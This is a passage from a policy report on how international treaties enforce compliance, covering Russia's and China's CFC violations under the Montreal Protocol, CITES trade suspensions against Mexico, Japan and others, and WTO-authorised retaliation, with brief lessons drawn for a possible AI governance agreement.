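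Until then the aid had gone to companies that used the chemicals, such as manufacturers of spray cans and refrigerators. They had little reason to switch while Russian factories still sold cheap CFCs. edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia's CFC factories* reports that in October 1998 ten countries pledged $19 million, on top of GEF money, to compensate the producers for closing. The scheme eventually had about $27 million for seven companies.

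Russia missed its targets for 1999 and 2000. It stopped CFC production on 20 December 2000, more than six months late, according to UNEP's *Decision XIII/17*. The data for 2001, noted in UNEP's *Decision XIV/35*, confirmed that production and consumption had ended. The Parties commended Russia and closed the matter without suspending any of its rights.

### Whether help or threats worked in Russia

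Much of the fall in Russia's production of ozone-depleting substances came from its economic collapse rather than from assistance or penalties. Russia admitted that the collapse, not its policies, had kept it within its limits through 1995. The World Bank's *Implementation Completion Report* (2004) gives production figures for the decline and the period that followed.

| Year | Russian production (ozone-weighted tonnes) |
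|---|---|
| 1992 | 74,513 |
| 1998 | 14,196 |
| 1999 | 18,778 |
| 2000 | 28,975 |

Output doubled in the two years before the factories closed, after the Parties had issued their caution. The caution did not stop the increase, and the factories had room to expand because the collapse had left them standing, with capacity for 140,000 tonnes a year. Production ended only when the owners were being paid to close. The payment scheme cost about 90 cents per kilogram of the last year's output and permanently shut the capacity by mid-2001. The World Bank, which organized the scheme, concluded that the payments were decisive. It was assessing its own work, but the timing supports its view.

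The formal threats look weak by comparison. The GEF Independent Evaluation Office counted 38 decisions by the Parties on 15 former communist countries. Many of these decisions raised the possibility of sanctions, and many of the countries were late, but the office found that the Parties never imposed sanctions. The limits on Russia's exports are an exception if they count as a sanction. Still, a government watching these cases would have learned that it could miss a deadline by a year and lose nothing, as long as it kept reporting and making progress.

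The aid was itself a form of pressure, because Russia had to answer questions and present plans to get the next instalment. In the condition G < p × L, paying for new equipment reduces G, the gain from violating, and the prospect of further payment increases L, the loss that follows. Werksman expected the GEF's money to outweigh the economic effect of the trade restrictions. He also thought that Article 4 would have made withdrawing from the Protocol awkward for Russia, which would have lost export markets among the Parties. The case is therefore good evidence for conditional payment backed by a penalty for leaving, but it offers little evidence that a caution alone can change a large country's behaviour.

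Nobody knows what Russia would have done without the money. The GEF evaluators looked for similar countries that had received no aid and stayed outside the Protocol, but found none that were suitable. By July 2008, only Timor-Leste and San Marino had not joined.

Their account of Kazakhstan shows that aid works less well when compliance depends on continued enforcement. Kazakhstan went on importing CFCs after its deadline, agreed a new timetable with the Parties in 2001, and received $5.4 million from the GEF. It eliminated 83% of the amount the project had aimed for and finished phasing out CFCs a year late. Then it resumed imports of methyl bromide, a pesticide it had promised to give up. In Russia, donors had paid to close seven companies' production lines, which was hard to reverse. Compliance in Kazakhstan depended on officials enforcing import rules every year, but the project had trained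 about 1% of customs officers, and the national ozone office in charge relied entirely on foreign grants and contracts. That fits the Chayeses' account of states that lack capacity, but the government's failure to fund its own regulator may also show that it cared little about complying.

### The return of CFC-11

Russia had announced its own violation. The most serious known violation since then came to light only because scientists were measuring the air.

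CFC-11 was widely used to make insulating foam. The Protocol required all countries to end production by 2010, apart from exempted uses, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006. The concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere should therefore have kept falling steadily as old foam and equipment released what was left. Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018) that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, an increase of about a quarter. Old foam could not easily explain a rise of that size, so somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

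Measurements at remote sites can show that emissions have risen, but they cannot locate the source precisely. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) used frequent readings from two stations downwind of China, at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma. They estimated where the gas came from by combining spikes in the readings with models of how the wind had carried the air. Emissions from eastern China were 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000 tonnes, and the increase came mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40–60% of the global rise. The rest may have come from China or elsewhere, but most of the world had no station close enough to tell. Lundberg and colleagues treat the finding as evidence that China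 increased production in violation of its commitments.

Emissions then fell quickly. Two papers published in 2021 estimated that global emissions dropped by 18,000 tonnes (± 6,000) between 2018 and 2019, back to about their 2008–2012 level. They also estimated that emissions from eastern China in 2019 were 10,000 tonnes (± 3,000) below their 2014–2017 average. All these ranges are one standard deviation, so the true values could well lie outside them. But foam releases its gas slowly, and the researchers thought eastern China might contain up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than before the violation began.

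### How the Parties handled China

The Parties never declared China in noncompliance over CFC-11. In 2018 they asked their scientific and technical panels to investigate. In 2019 they adopted a decision encouraging all Parties to identify and prevent illegal production and trade, and to report significant cases and their causes, according to the WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol*. The Multilateral Fund, which had paid China to close its CFC factories, asked for reports on China's monitoring and enforcement. China inspected foam manufacturers and prosecuted some offenders, but the illegal quantities it reported were far smaller than the estimates from atmospheric measurements.

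The procedure itself is one reason for this mild treatment. The Environmental Investigation Agency notes that the Implementation Committee considers only production that a Party has reported above its limit. The Parties have never defined illegal production or treated it as a compliance issue. A factory that hides its output from its own government therefore does not appear in the data the Committee checks. No other Party brought a complaint, though any could have done so and published measurements would seem to qualify as supporting evidence.

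In 2025 Israel reported that its use of HCFCs in the previous year had exceeded its limit of 1.6 tonnes by at least 2.7 tonnes. UNEP lists this as a case of noncompliance, in which the Committee noted Israel's explanation and its work on a plan to return to compliance. Yet thousands of tonnes of unexplained emissions in a much larger country led only to a general decision addressed to all countries. A procedure that relies on self-reporting probably has to be gentle with countries that report honestly, or they would stop reporting, but that doesn't justify being gentle with countries that don't.

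Publicity probably contributed to the quick fall in emissions, since China tightened its inspections after the first paper appeared in May 2018. But part of the fall may have come before the publicity, because one of the 2021 papers, which also tracked two related chemicals, found signs that production had begun to decline in 2017–2018. The producers were also probably private firms breaking Chinese law, in which case the government had its own reasons to stop them and gained little from defending them. The case shows that outside scientists can expose a violation in a powerful country and that the violation may then stop without any penalty, but it leaves open what the Parties would do if a powerful government had ordered the production itself.

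The Montreal Protocol's detection of violations is even harder to copy for AI than its diplomacy. CFC-11 mixes into air that anybody can sample outside the producer's borders, yet researchers took more than five years to notice the extra emissions and another year to trace them. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not which model it is training or whether the training breaks a rule.

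### Gaps in monitoring and trade controls

Since 2018 the Parties have been discussing how to close the gaps that the CFC-11 case exposed. They have begun to assess sites for new atmospheric monitoring stations, and in November 2025 they held an informal meeting in Nairobi on licensing, illegal trade and reporting. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, argued for much stricter rules in its briefing for that meeting, but many of the briefing's figures come from the Secretariat.

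The Protocol requires every Party to license imports and exports of controlled chemicals. In a review of 100 licensing systems, the Secretariat found that only 70 explicitly required a licence for exports, about a quarter covered goods in transit, and only 25 were fully electronic and connected to customs clearance. Parties have to report that they have set up a system, but nobody routinely checks whether it works. Reporting where imports came from is voluntary, and between 79 and 87 Parties a year have not done so, which makes it hard to spot what is missing by comparing one country's exports with another's imports. Parties must report production and trade data every year, yet almost 18% missed the deadline in 2023, the worst result in ten years.

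Smuggling is profitable and hard to detect. The European industry estimated in 2022 that illegal trade might account for as much as 30% of the market in HFCs and similar gases, though legitimate producers have an interest in a high figure. Legally produced CFCs could also be diverted to forbidden uses. Companies may still make CFCs as raw material for other chemicals, and in 2023 they made about 222,000 tonnes, nearly all for this purpose. That was 50% more than total CFC production in 1998. The Parties have little information on what happens to these CFCs, and the Committee does not treat diversion as a compliance issue.

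The agency wants the Parties to define illegal production and trade, let the Committee examine problems that affect many countries, and have someone check national licensing systems. In 1998 the Parties agreed to reconsider the noncompliance procedure by the end of 2003 unless they decided otherwise. In 2002 some of them proposed strengthening it but withdrew the proposal for lack of consensus, and there has been no review since. The procedure was not among the subjects set for discussion in Nairobi.

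## Suspending trade with offending members: the wildlife trade convention CITES

The Montreal Protocol's Parties almost never used their power to suspend a violator's trading rights. The members of CITES, the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora, have used a similar power against dozens of countries, although the treaty does not mention such a power.

### How a suspension works

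CITES dates from 1973, has 185 members and regulates trade through permits. The convention sorts species into three appendices, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species* explains. Appendix I lists species threatened with extinction and, with rare exemptions, prohibits international commercial trade in them. Appendix II lists species that could decline without trade controls. Appendix III covers species that one country has asked the others to help it regulate.

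According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report* (2025), every member must pass a law to carry out the treaty and name a Management Authority, which issues permits, and a Scientific Authority, which advises it. Members also send their trade records to the CITES Secretariat each year. A company exporting crocodile skins needs a permit from its own government, and customs officers in the importing country check it. If officials in the exporting country sell permits, or never find out how many crocodiles are left, the permit is worthless. A recommendation to suspend trade is a request that all members stop accepting that country's permits.

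The treaty itself provides for little more than a discussion. Under Article XIII, reproduced in CITES's *Introduction from the sea of sei whales (Balaenoptera borealis) by Japan* (2018), the Secretariat contacts a member if satisfied that trade is harming a listed species or that the member is not carrying out the treaty effectively. The member replies with the facts and, where appropriate, proposes a remedy. The next conference of all the members then "may make whatever recommendations it deems appropriate."

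The members built an enforcement system on that phrase. They delegated individual cases to a smaller body, the Standing Committee, and in 2007 set out their practice in a guide attached to Resolution Conf. 14.3. Under the guide's 2019 version, measures start with advice and special reports, then move to written cautions, public notices and a compliance action plan with a timetable. The Committee may recommend suspending trade if the problem persists and the country shows "no intention to achieve compliance." TRAFFIC's *How is CITES sharpening its teeth for better compliance* notes that the Committee can hold off while a country is making progress.

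A suspension can cover one species, all commercial trade in listed species, or all trade in them, and a country can be under several suspensions at once, according to CITES. Suspensions never cover other goods, so members stop buying the offender's snakeskins and mahogany but keep buying its oil, cars and coffee. A general trade sanction would block those too.

### Why members follow a recommendation that does not bind them

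Neither the guide nor a recommendation under it is legally binding. Law professor Voigt and former CITES secretary-general Scanlon write that the guidelines depend largely on continuing goodwill. They also cite former Secretariat staff as saying that Switzerland, the treaty's depositary, often questioned the legal basis for suspensions.

Members can still lawfully act on a recommendation, because Article XIV preserves their right to adopt stricter domestic measures than the treaty requires, up to a complete ban on trade in a species. An importing country already checks permits, so it can refuse those from one country with little more than a notice to customs. It usually loses little by doing so, because its traders can buy skins or timber elsewhere. If it keeps accepting permits that the Committee has found unreliable, it risks importing illegally traded wildlife.

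A suspension can also have most of its effect when only a few large buyers enforce it. When CITES recommended suspending trade with Mexico on 27 March 2023, the US Fish and Wildlife Service stopped the shipments the same day, JD Supra reports. An exporter that sells mainly to the United States then loses most of its market, even if other countries do nothing. Scanlon suggests that consistent practice could eventually become customary international law if members come to believe that they are legally obliged to follow it.

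### What leads to a suspension

Inadequate national law is a common reason for suspending trade. A country cannot carry out the treaty if it has no power to punish smugglers or seize their goods. According to CITES, only 108 of its 184 members (59%) had legislation in the top category in 2022. The Committee can recommend suspending trade with members that fail to act, although CITES rules let it give more time to countries that joined less than eight years ago.

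In January 2016, the Committee imposed or threatened sanctions for three other reasons. It gave fourteen members 60 days to submit missing annual reports or face possible sanctions, Save the Elephants reported. It suspended trade in particular species because exports seemed unsustainable, including corals from Fiji, seahorses from Guinea and Senegal, and grey parrots from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which had exceeded its quotas and lacked data on how many parrots were left. It also suspended trade with Nigeria, Angola and Laos because they had not reported on their plans to stop ivory trafficking (Cruise 2016, *Trade Sanctions for Three Countries Over Illegal Ivory*).

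The Secretariat in Geneva can check fairly easily whether a law, a report or a plan exists, but it is much harder to check what happens in forests and on farms. Cambodia exports long-tailed macaques for medical research, and critics suspect that farms pass off wild monkeys as captive-bred. The Secretariat gave Cambodia a list of reforms in November 2025. Flynn (2026) reports in *Cambodia was told to clean up its monkey trade* that almost a year later the Secretariat still could not "confirm or rule out" fraud or corruption in the trade.

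### The record

In *Enforcing CITES* (2013), the environmental lawyer Peter Sand counted at least 43 countries, both members and non-members, against which CITES had used suspensions since 1985. He calls the system "collective retorsion" (retorsion is an unfriendly but lawful response to another state's conduct). In *International protection of endangered species in the face of wildlife trade* (2017), he treats the system as a success, at least by measures such as how long suspended countries take to return to compliance.

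Recent suspensions have varied greatly in length. Mexico's lasted less than three weeks. Oman's ran from February 2024 to May 2026, according to CITES's *Withdrawal of a recommendation to suspend trade* (2026). Laos's began in 2023, because the country had failed to act against trafficking networks and had poor control of bear and tiger farms, and the Committee lifted it in November 2026. UA.News' *CITES lifts trade sanctions against Laos* reports that investigators found 35 illegal wildlife shops in two Laotian cities in 2025, and that six or seven were still active by August 2026. Some conservationists thought it was too early to lift the suspension, because Laos had yet to prosecute the people who run the networks.

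Suspensions for a single species can last much longer. CITES found that some had been in place for more than 20 years by early 2016. Of the 24 members that had been under one for over two years, only four had laws that seemed to meet the treaty's requirements, and five had sent no annual report since 2010. Their governments often wanted the suspensions lifted but said they lacked the money or expertise to do what CITES asked. According to CITES, 66 such suspensions were still in force in January 2018, each for one species in one country. The review that produces these suspensions covered 91 cases by early 2025, not all of them suspended, according to CITES's *Review of Significant Trade in specimens of Appendix-II species*.

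How quickly a suspension ends is therefore an unreliable measure of success. A government that can write a law or a plan may get a suspension lifted quickly, while one that can't pay for a survey of its parrot populations may wait for decades.

### Mexico and the totoaba

Poachers in Mexico's Gulf of California catch the totoaba, a fish whose swim bladder is highly valued in traditional Chinese medicine. Their nets also kill the vaquita, the world's smallest porpoise, of which about a dozen remain. In November 2022 the Standing Committee asked Mexico to prepare a compliance action plan, according to CITES's *Compliance action plan of Mexico on Totoaba (Totoaba macdonaldi)* (2023). Mexico submitted one in February. The Secretariat judged it inadequate and, on 27 March, recommended that members suspend all commercial trade in listed species with Mexico, Reuters reported.

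The suspension hit exporters unconnected to totoaba, such as those selling crocodile skins, mahogany, pet spiders, orchids and cactuses, according to ICSF. Mexico's foreign ministry complained of "unequal treatment," The Canary reported, but a high-level delegation spent four days in Geneva working with the Secretariat. The Secretariat received a revised plan on 7 April. It found the plan adequate and withdrew the recommendation with immediate effect, CITES (2023) announced.

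The suspension was very effective at getting a document out of Mexico's government. But Mexico Today pointed out at the time that it penalized Mexico for an inadequate plan rather than for the latest poaching, and that Mexico could end it with little effort by meeting only the formal requirements of the rules.

Later events largely support this. By November 2026 the Secretariat had credited Mexico with meeting 92 of the plan's 101 goals, according to La Razón's *México mantiene pendientes nueve metas para proteger a la vaquita marina* (2026). The Committee refused to treat the other nine as met, although the deadline had arrived. But it also softened its draft by removing an instruction to decide on further measures at its next meeting, according to Excélsior's *Batean a México por no proteger a la vaquita marina*.

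Less than a month before, Mexico had cut by 86% the area where it permanently banned gillnets, the nets that kill vaquitas. A Mexican court has since provisionally found that the new rules weaken protection, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Mexican Court Grants Limited Protection to Vaquita, Recognizes Rules Rollback* (2026). However, ABC Color's *La situación de la vaquita marina mexicana, a examen* (2026) reports that CITES's secretary-general praised Mexico for placing concrete blocks in the water to keep out large nets, and that Mexican studies suggest vaquita numbers are slowly rising.

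The poachers' trade was already illegal, so the suspension did not affect them. It could work only if the government cared enough about its leather and orchid exporters to police a fishery those exporters had no part in, and to keep policing it after the suspension ended.

### Japan and sei whale meat

Japanese research ships killed up to 134 sei whales a year in the North Pacific, according to the Animal Welfare Institute, a campaign group. Crews kept earplugs, eye lenses and other samples for laboratories, and froze the meat and blubber for sale. CITES counts landing an animal taken on the high seas as international trade. For an Appendix I species, the government must first certify that the specimen is not for "primarily commercial purposes." Japan had formally exempted itself from the listing of some sei whale stocks, but not the North Pacific stock. It argued that the landings were part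 of scientific research and that the whaling convention required it to use the carcasses.

In March 2018 a Secretariat team visited Japan, including its fish markets. That October the Standing Committee found that landing the meat and blubber violated the treaty. CITES's *Summary* (2018) records that Japan promised to delay its ships' departure and to issue no more certificates for these whales before the Committee's next meeting. Two days after the finding, Japanese officials said they would revise the programme, according to Yamaguchi (2018), in *Japan to revise northern Pacific sei whaling program*.

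If Japan failed to comply, the Committee would consider recommending that it stop issuing the certificates. Only Japan could have carried out this recommendation, because the meat never passed through another country. The Animal Welfare Institute noted that further measures could include an embargo on Japan's trade in other listed species, which other members could have enforced.

National Geographic concluded that the threat worked, and Japan did stop hunting sei whales on the high seas. But in 2019 Japan also left the International Whaling Commission and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters, where landing a whale is not international trade. It no longer needed a research programme to obtain whale meat, so complying with CITES meant giving up a hunt that was already becoming less valuable.

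Japan also kept the proceeds of the violation. In July 2020 it reported that all the old stock of meat and blubber had gone to domestic buyers and that its law did not allow retrospective confiscation (CITES, *Introduction from the sea of sei whale (Balaenoptera borealis) by Japan*, 2022). The Committee closed the case in March 2022 (CITES, 2022). The violation began in 2002 (Scoop, *Sei whale compliance issue at CITES Standing Committee*, 2019), so CITES took 16 years to reach a finding. By contrast, Mexico faced a suspension four months after the Committee asked it for a plan. Japan's prompt promises explain part of the difference, but Voigt and Scanlon also criticize CITES for using suspensions inconsistently.

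### American sanctions on Taiwan

A large importer can also impose sanctions on its own. In the early 1990s conservationists regarded China and Taiwan as major markets for rhinoceros horn and tiger parts. Taiwan's disputed status as a state kept it from joining CITES. In September 1993 the US government certified both China and Taiwan under the Pelly Amendment, a law that lets the president restrict imports from countries whose nationals undermine a wildlife treaty. The Standing Committee also urged CITES members to consider stricter domestic measures against the two.

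In April 1994 President Clinton announced a ban on wildlife products from Taiwan, which took effect that August. Taiwan strengthened its wildlife law that autumn, and the United States lifted the ban in mid-1995. Clinton imposed no ban on China, on the grounds that it had made more progress, though China was also a much more important country to avoid offending.

The American action was quick and seems to have worked, but one government chose the target, whereas the collective process at least required other countries to agree. The two also reinforced each other, since the Committee's appeal made it harder to dismiss the American ban as protectionism.

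By then the law allowed Clinton to ban any Taiwanese product, and a ban on electronics would have hurt Taiwan far more. It would also have hurt American buyers and put a much larger trading relationship at risk. In the terms used earlier, general sanctions increase L, the loss to the violator, but reduce c, the chance that other countries will carry out the threat. Suspending trade only in the regulated goods reduces L but increases c, which helps explain why CITES members have been willing to do it so often.

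### Objections to suspensions

Voigt and Scanlon found 31 suspensions in place, all against developing countries. Weaker states complain of a similar imbalance in financial blacklists. Defenders of the CITES suspensions can reply that much of the world's traded wildlife comes from developing countries, and that the guide tells the Committee to consider a country's capacity and offer help before it recommends a suspension. That is a fair answer where help arrives, but a poor one for governments that have spent ten or twenty years under a suspension because they cannot afford the required studies.

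Bans may also drive trade underground. If they raise the price of a species, poaching becomes more profitable. A statistical study described by Emory University (2022) compared species under CITES trade bans with other species and found mixed effects. The ocelot was among the mammals whose status improved. The study examined bans on trade in a species rather than suspensions of trade with a country.

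Nigerian rosewood is a more direct test. Nigeria supplied over 60% of China's rosewood imports, and its environment minister had signed nearly 3,000 export permits. After CITES suspended the trade in 2018, China's imports from Nigeria fell 30-fold within a year and its total rosewood imports fell by more than half, according to Forest Trends' *CITES takes unprecedented steps to stop the illegal African rosewood trade*. The drop in total imports suggests that other suppliers did not make up for the lost Nigerian wood. Customs figures miss smuggling, but shiploads of logs are much harder to hide than fish bladders. Suspension worked well here because the traffickers depended on official permits.

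Ten southern African countries have threatened to withdraw from CITES over its limits on trade in ivory and rhino horn, according to the Oxford Martin School. Withdrawal would not free them from trade suspensions, because members may trade with a non-party only if it issues comparable documents, and the Committee can recommend suspending trade with one that doesn't. A country that leaves or never joins can therefore face nearly the same loss as a member that breaks the rules.

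A suspended country can lose no more than its legal trade in listed species. When Mexico's suspension began in March 2023, six other countries were under equally broad suspensions: Afghanistan, Djibouti, Liberia, Libya, São Tomé and Príncipe, and Somalia. Several were in or emerging from conflict, and their governments had more urgent concerns than wildlife exports. An AI agreement that suspended chip sales would affect more countries, since most need to import advanced chips, but it would do little to a country that could make enough of its own.

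## Retaliation authorized by a tribunal: the World Trade Organization

At the WTO, the country that won the case retaliates alone, and arbitrators can cap the amount, whereas CITES members suspend trade with an offender together and without calculating how much it will lose. The WTO opened in 1995 as the successor to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty that remains the core of its rules on goods. Among other things, members promise to keep tariffs below agreed ceilings and not to favour one member's products over another's.

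### From complaint to retaliation

Only governments can bring cases, so a company that loses sales has to persuade its own government to act. The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* sets a time limit for almost every step.

| Step | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The two governments negotiate in private | 60 days |
| Panel | Three experts hear the case and issue a report | 6 months, or 9 at most |
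| Appeal | Three of the Appellate Body's seven members review points of law | 60 days, or 90 at most |
| Time to comply | The loser changes its law or policy | Normally up to 15 months |
| Compliance review | A panel, usually the original one, decides whether the change is enough | 90 days |
| Arbitration | Arbitrators set the maximum retaliation | 60 days |
| Authorization | The members approve the retaliation | A meeting after the award |

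The maximum periods add up to nearly three years. Howse (2026), in *The World Trade Organization After Trump*, thinks a case that uses every step could easily take that long, and many take longer. China complained about American clean-energy tax credits in March 2024 and the panel reported in January 2026, so consultation and the panel alone took 22 months (The Business Times, *WTO panel backs China in case against US clean energy subsidies*, 2026).

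A winner usually retaliates by putting high tariffs on a list of the loser's exports. The loser can instead offer compensation, such as lower tariffs on other goods, but it doesn't have to.

Under GATT, members had to agree by consensus to set up a panel, adopt its report or permit retaliation, so the accused country could block each step. Under the WTO's rule, which lawyers call negative consensus, each step goes ahead unless every member present agrees to stop it, and the country requesting the step is unlikely to agree. An accused government can still block a complainant's first request for a panel, but not the second (The Brussels Times, *EU challenges Chinese patent court powers in pivotal WTO dispute*, 2026). The WTO treaty itself prevents a country from vetoing its own punishment, whereas the Montreal Protocol's Parties relied on an informal practice to overrule Russia's objection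 in 1995.

### How much the winner may retaliate

WTO rules require retaliation to be "equivalent" to the harm the complainant suffers. Arbitrators estimate that harm by comparing the complainant's trade with a guess at what it would have been if the losing party had complied. *The ‘Equivalent’ Standard in WTO Arbitrations of Trade Remedy Disputes* finds that even choosing a reasonable scenario for comparison was difficult in two cases about duties on allegedly underpriced or subsidized imports.

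Downs and colleagues argued that a punishment must cancel the violator's gain, whether or not it matches the harm to others. The WTO generally limits retaliation to the harm done to the complaining country, even if the violator gains more. If a rule costs foreign exporters $100 million a year but helps a government win an election, the government may be glad to keep the rule and accept $100 million of retaliation. Countries without a case of their own can't add to the penalty. The WTO applies a looser standard to certain subsidies. In 2000, arbitrators allowed Canada to retaliate against Brazilian aircraft subsidies up to their full amount, regardless of Canada's own losses.

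A small country that wins a case often has little to retaliate with. If it buys mostly medicines and machine parts from the loser, taxing those imports would hurt its own people more than the loser. The WTO therefore allows cross-retaliation, which means retaliating in a different field from the violation. According to *Dispute Settlement*, a training text from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the winner should start in the same sector, may move to another sector under the same agreement, and may turn to a different agreement as a last resort. A country that wins a case about goods might then stop protecting the loser's patents and copyrights, provided it shows that the narrower options would not be practicable or effective.

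As Howse notes, the WTO also offers no relief for past harm and no emergency order to stop a measure while the case runs. Suppose an illegal import ban is worth $100 million a year to the government that imposed it, and the case takes three years. At a discount rate of 10%, the ban is worth $249 million today over that period. If the government lifts the ban the day before retaliation starts, it keeps the whole sum. Threatening heavier retaliation would not change this, because a government that plans to stop in time never faces it. If the case takes seven years, the gain rises to $487 million. For a case of a given length, only a backdated penalty or an interim order would reduce the gain.

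### Meat labels, cotton and online gambling

In 2008 the United States began requiring shops to label beef and pork with the countries where the animals were born, raised and slaughtered. American meatpackers had to keep foreign animals separate, which was expensive, so they bought fewer from Canada and Mexico. Both countries filed complaints at the WTO that December and won on appeal in 2012. In May 2013, on the deadline for complying, the United States issued a new rule that required even more detail, and it lost again. On 7 December 2015 arbitrators authorized Canada to retaliate against C$1.055 billion of trade a year and Mexico against US$228 million. Congress repealed the labelling requirement for beef and pork eleven days later, before either country had imposed a tariff in retaliation.

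Canada had published a list of possible targets two years earlier, including wine, apples and furniture from many American states. Producers of those goods had no stake in meat labels, but they strongly wanted to keep their Canadian customers. The House of Representatives voted for repeal in June 2015, soon after the final legal defeat and before anyone knew how much retaliation the WTO would authorize. This is about as clear a success for threatened retaliation as the WTO has had, but it took seven years. Canada recovered none of its losses between the 2013 deadline and the repeal, which came to more than C$2.5 billion at the arbitrators' rate.

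Brazil challenged American cotton subsidies in 2002 and won, but the United States changed only some of them. In 2009 arbitrators set a formula that allowed Brazil about $829 million of retaliation for the following year. Because the sum was so large, Brazil could take part of it by suspending American intellectual property rights. It published a list of 102 products that would face higher tariffs and prepared measures against patents and copyrights. In April 2010, days before the tariffs were due to start, the United States agreed to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton farmers while keeping most of the subsidies. It stopped paying in 2013, and in 2014 the two countries settled the case for a final $300 million.

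Brazil got money, and its threat to American drug and film companies probably helped. But cotton growers in West Africa, whom the subsidies also hurt, got nothing from the fund. In a foreword to *WTO Retaliation* (Limenta, 2017), the law professor Michael Ewing-Chow warns that such settlements often lack transparency and may affect other members, particularly developing countries.

Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of about 100,000 people, had a large online gambling industry. American law barred that industry from serving customers in the United States but allowed some domestic remote betting on horse races. Antigua filed a WTO complaint in 2003 and won in 2005, and a second ruling in 2007 found that the United States had not complied. Antigua asked to retaliate by $3.44 billion a year. The arbitrators assumed that the United States could have complied by opening only its remote horse-race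 betting to Antigua, and authorized $21 million a year. They let Antigua suspend protection of American intellectual property up to that value, because tariffs on the few goods it imported would have hurt mainly Antiguans.

The members authorized this retaliation in January 2013, but Antigua has never used it. American officials warned that using it would amount to government-authorized piracy and hurt Antigua's chances of a settlement. The United States had already begun withdrawing its original promise on gambling in 2007, and it offered other trading partners compensation. Cross-retaliation gave Antigua a legal way to target valuable American assets, but it couldn't protect the country's tiny economy from the consequences.

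### The record

By the end of 2024, WTO members had filed 631 complaints, which led to 376 panels and 297 panel reports, according to *WTO Dispute Settlement* (Ala'i, 2026). Arbitrators have set the amount of retaliation allowed in only about twenty cases. Governments have retaliated in about six, including disputes over European restrictions on bananas and hormone-treated beef, an American tax break for exporters, and subsidies to Airbus and Boeing.

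WTO cases, unlike CITES suspensions, often target powerful countries. *Litigating Rivalry* (Comerma, 2026) counts 165 complaints against the United States between 1995 and September 2025, 98 against the European Union, 53 against China and 11 against Russia, together about half of all complaints. The United States brought 23 of the complaints against China. These figures don't measure who breaks the rules most, because, as Comerma explains, governments sue only when they expect enough political and economic benefit to justify a case. When an illegal tariff harms several exporting countries, each may also wait for another to pay for the lawsuit.

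Estimates of compliance with adverse rulings mostly fall between 80% and 90%. They are probably somewhat high, since a revised law often counts as compliance if nobody challenges it. Howse doubts that the WTO has raised compliance above its level under GATT, and most of the studies he cites find no increase. If he is right, that supports the Chayeses, because GATT had almost no usable penalties. But a GATT member could block a ruling it meant to ignore, so the rulings that took effect were ones the losers were willing to accept. A similar compliance rate at the WTO, where losers cannot block rulings, could be a considerable achievement.

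### Does retaliation induce compliance or price a breach?

Trade lawyers disagree about what retaliation is for. The treaty calls it temporary and states that neither retaliation nor compensation is preferable to full compliance, which suggests that members must obey rulings and that retaliation exists to make them. But a penalty equal to the harm suggests that members may break the rules if they accept the penalty. This resembles efficient breach in contract law, where one side gains more from breaking a promise than the other loses, so it can pay full damages and still come out ahead.

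The European Union behaved as if it could keep breaking the rules as long as it accepted retaliation. The United States imposed tariffs worth $191 million a year over bananas in 1999, and a further $117 million over the European ban on hormone-treated beef. Howse recounts that the European Union endured the sanctions for years without challenging the tribunal's authority. In the beef case, it kept the ban and in 2009 began to give the United States greater access for hormone-free beef. In the meat-labelling case, by contrast, the United States complied, because the rule was unpopular and had few defenders in Congress once other industries faced losses.

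A third view is that retaliation restores the balance of benefits that the violation upset. Spamann, in *The Myth of 'Rebalancing' Retaliation in WTO Dispute Settlement Practice*, rejects this as a misunderstanding of how retaliation works. Limenta thinks retaliation can serve several purposes at once, including pushing both sides towards a settlement, as happened in the cotton dispute.

The disagreement affects how an agreement should set penalties. If the aim is to let governments break a rule and compensate for it, the penalty should equal the harm to everyone affected and start on the day of the breach. A government under intense domestic pressure can then pay and remain a member instead of withdrawing. If the aim is to stop violations, the penalty has to exceed the violator's gain, increase over time and preferably involve more countries than the complainant. An AI agreement could reasonably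 charge for a late report or an unpaid inspection fee. It could not sensibly sell permission to train a system that might cause a catastrophe, because the country paying would impose the danger on everyone else and might be unable to compensate them afterwards.

### The loss of the Appellate Body

Members fill vacancies on the Appellate Body by ordinary consensus, not negative consensus, so any one of them can block an appointment. The United States began doing so in 2017. In December 2019 the terms of two of the last three judges ended, leaving one judge when an appeal requires three.

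American officials of both parties had complained that the judges were inventing obligations. They particularly disliked rulings against anti-dumping duties. Howse thinks these rulings left governments too little room to respond to political pressure at home. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), the United States has listed 56 examples of overreach between 2000 and 2019. On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members to start filling the vacancies. It was the 102nd such proposal, and the United States blocked it.

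Panels still issue reports, but the members can't adopt a report while an appeal is pending, and they can't authorize retaliation without adopting it. A losing government can therefore block a case indefinitely by appealing to a body with no judges, which trade lawyers call appealing into the void. Ala'i counts 31 disputes appealed this way. EIN Presswire's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (2026) reports that the United States appealed within weeks of the panel report in the clean-energy case, and China's victory therefore has no legal effect.

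In 2020 the European Union, China, Brazil and others created a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Its members promise to send appeals in disputes with one another to arbitrators instead of appealing into the void. By April 2026 it covered 61 WTO members and 60% of world trade, according to the EEAS's *EU Statements as Delivered at the Regular DSB Meeting of 21 April* (2026). The United States has not joined. The arrangement had handled only two appeals by March 2026, but its members settle some disputes because they know an appeal would lead to a binding decision.

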